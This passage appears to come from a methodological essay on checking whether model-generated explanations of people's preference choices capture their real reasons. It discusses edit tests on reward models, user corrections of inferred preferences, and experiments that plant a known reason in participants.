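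Bad edits probably don't explain most of these failures, though they may explain some. In a separate check on 50 pairs, two model judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing the right feature and little else. The test is lenient in counting any movement of the score in the expected direction. In one pair about waves, removing an invitation to clarify the question lowered the better reply's score only from 4.63 to 4.31. The invitation contributed to the score, but the reply would have won easily without it, since the other reply had scored −4.16.

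The same test would be much harder to run on people. A reward model scores each reply, so researchers can detect a contribution too small to change the winner, but a person usually gives only a choice. A reward model also has no memory of earlier scores, whereas a user who sees the edited pair a minute later may repeat the first choice to be consistent, or may notice that the source is gone and guess what the researchers want to know. Waiting a month would weaken these effects, but the user's tastes or mood might have changed by then. Showing the edited pair to other people would reveal what influences people in general, not what influenced this user.

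People's choices are also noisy. Suppose that removing the source lowers the chance of choosing A from 90% to 30% for users who chose A for its source, and leaves it at 90% for users who wanted a short reply. With the same starting odds as before, a switch to B raises the probability that the source was the reason from 29% to 74%, and staying with A lowers it to 12%. A single question can therefore provide useful evidence, but researchers can't ask one person the same question 30 times, as they can with a model.

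A reward model is not a reliable substitute for the person either. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. A language model rewrote each reply to strengthen the feature, then rewrote it again to weaken the feature. The researchers compared these two versions so that both replies in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and across all the features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. An explanation that passes when a reward model scores the edits could therefore easily fail when people judge them.

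The same study suggests how edits can expose a lucky rationale. In a sample of ordinary preference data, when only one reply had jargon, people chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Jargon was less closely associated with people's choices in the edited pairs, where it was the main difference between the replies. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it stands alone. Another possibility is that replies with jargon also tend to have something else that people like, in which case a rationale that credited the jargon would have been lucky.

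These participants judged edited pairs without having chosen between the originals. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking the same people again. Practising lawyers compared AI-written legal documents, and some returned to judge pairs in which the researchers had reversed which document was longer. But Yang and colleagues say this doesn't separate a bias toward length from a judgment of quality. It is difficult to lengthen a legal document without changing its quality, and lengthening reply A would raise the same problem.

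### Letting people correct the explanation

Researchers can also show people what a model has inferred about them and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. They had a language model list reasons for choosing various options, then condense the list into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each participant made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences, which they could accept or remove. Others could change each inference on a five-level scale, from "skip" to "love" for films.

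The researchers then fitted two models to each person's choices, only one of which also used the person's corrections. For dilemmas, the corrections raised accuracy on choices left out of the fitting by 4.5 percentage points when people accepted or removed inferences and by 2.3 points when they changed the levels. For films, changing the levels raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences made no significant difference (−0.7 points). So in three of the four groups, people's corrections added information that their choices lacked. The corrections helped most when the model was fitted to only a few choices, and most users in the SynthesizeMe benchmark have only a few.

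The film group whose corrections didn't improve predictions still preferred the summaries that used them, and rated the corrected model's predictions more highly. This shows that people can approve of a description of themselves for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. They may like a summary because they helped to write it. The summaries could still have been accurate, since a true description of someone's tastes can fail to improve predictions.

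People in choice-blindness experiments have defended options they had rejected, as Wu found with AI responses, so people may also accept a plausible reason that played no part in their choice. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some participants were similarly generous toward explanations of an AI agent's behaviour. They acknowledged in interviews that an explanation didn't fit the agent's current strategy, but they had still rated it as good as the alternative or better because it could be valid for an agent with a different strategy. People may be stricter about explanations of themselves, though they would have a further motive to accept a flattering one.

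When false reasons sound good, a user's rejection of an explanation is stronger evidence than an acceptance. Suppose a model's explanation is that users chose A for its source. Users who did choose A for its source accept the explanation 95% of the time, and those who really wanted a short reply accept it 60% of the time, because checking sources sounds responsible. With the starting odds used above, an acceptance raises the probability that the source was the reason only from 29% to 39%, while a rejection lowers it to 5%. This kind of correction therefore catches a lucky rationale only when users recognise it as wrong, and they often accept one that appeals to them.

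Researchers could measure the size of this problem by mixing in decoys, such as inferences drawn from a stranger's choices. If users accepted the decoys nearly as often as the inferences about themselves, their acceptance would be little evidence that an inference stated their real reason. Asking users for their own reasons before showing them any would also help. In the film and dilemma experiments, participants could respond only to inferences on the ten dimensions, so they could not supply a reason the model had missed.

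### Planting the reason

In all the tests with people described so far, researchers have to infer the real reason. If they planted the reason themselves, they would know it and could count how often the outcome filter finds it. The simplest way is to give people a rule. Researchers could pay 100 people to choose the shorter of two replies and another 100 to choose the one with a source, then show a model the pairs and choices but not the rules.

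If A were short and sourced in every pair, as in the original one, all 200 people would choose A. Suppose the model explains these choices as in the earlier example, citing brevity in 50% of its attempts and the source in 20%. Before filtering, its rationales would name the planted reason 50% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second, or 35% overall. After filtering, these figures would rise to 67%, 27% and 47%, so filtering would seem to reveal more of the real reasons.

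But the rationales would be the same for both groups, with two-thirds citing brevity whether people had followed the rule about length or the rule about sources. A researcher who looked only at the rise from 35% to 47% could miss this, so the comparison between groups matters more than the overall score. If the filter were picking up people's reasons, rationales about sources would be more common in the group that had chosen by source. The researchers should also include pairs on which the two rules disagree, so that the filter could distinguish the groups by their choices.

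Researchers have run similar experiments on artificial choosers. In the control experiments with gambles, Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that their model's explanations shifted toward expected value when expected value had determined the choices. Hwang and colleagues planted the size of a cube as the reason for simulated preferences. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that planted reasons in people and counted how often model-written rationales recovered them. The older psychological literature may contain a closer match. Nisbett and Wilson planted influences on people's choices, but they tested people's own explanations.

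If researchers tell people which rule to use when choosing, they know the real reason for each choice, provided that people follow the rule. Researchers could check this with pairs on which only the assigned rule gives the observed choice. But a person who follows an instruction isn't choosing by taste, and the rule is easy to put into words. The filter would probably do better here than with ordinary users, whose reasons may be vague or mixed.

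Researchers could introduce a less obvious influence by changing the order of the replies. Suppose 60 of 100 users choose A when it comes first, and 40 of another 100 choose it when it comes second. If coming first never puts anyone off, about 20 of the 60 chose A because of its position. If all the surviving rationales for those 60 choices cite A's merits and not the order, about a third would omit something that affected the choice, though the researchers wouldn't know which ones. Some of those rationales could still be right if the order worked by making A seem better, as Sandis suggested for the stockings.

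The rules should also vary in how likely a model is to propose them. A model will often propose brevity or sources as reasons, but some people could instead get a rule to choose the reply with British spelling. If the model never proposes spelling, the filter can't keep a rationale that mentions it, no matter how many of those people's choices the model predicts.
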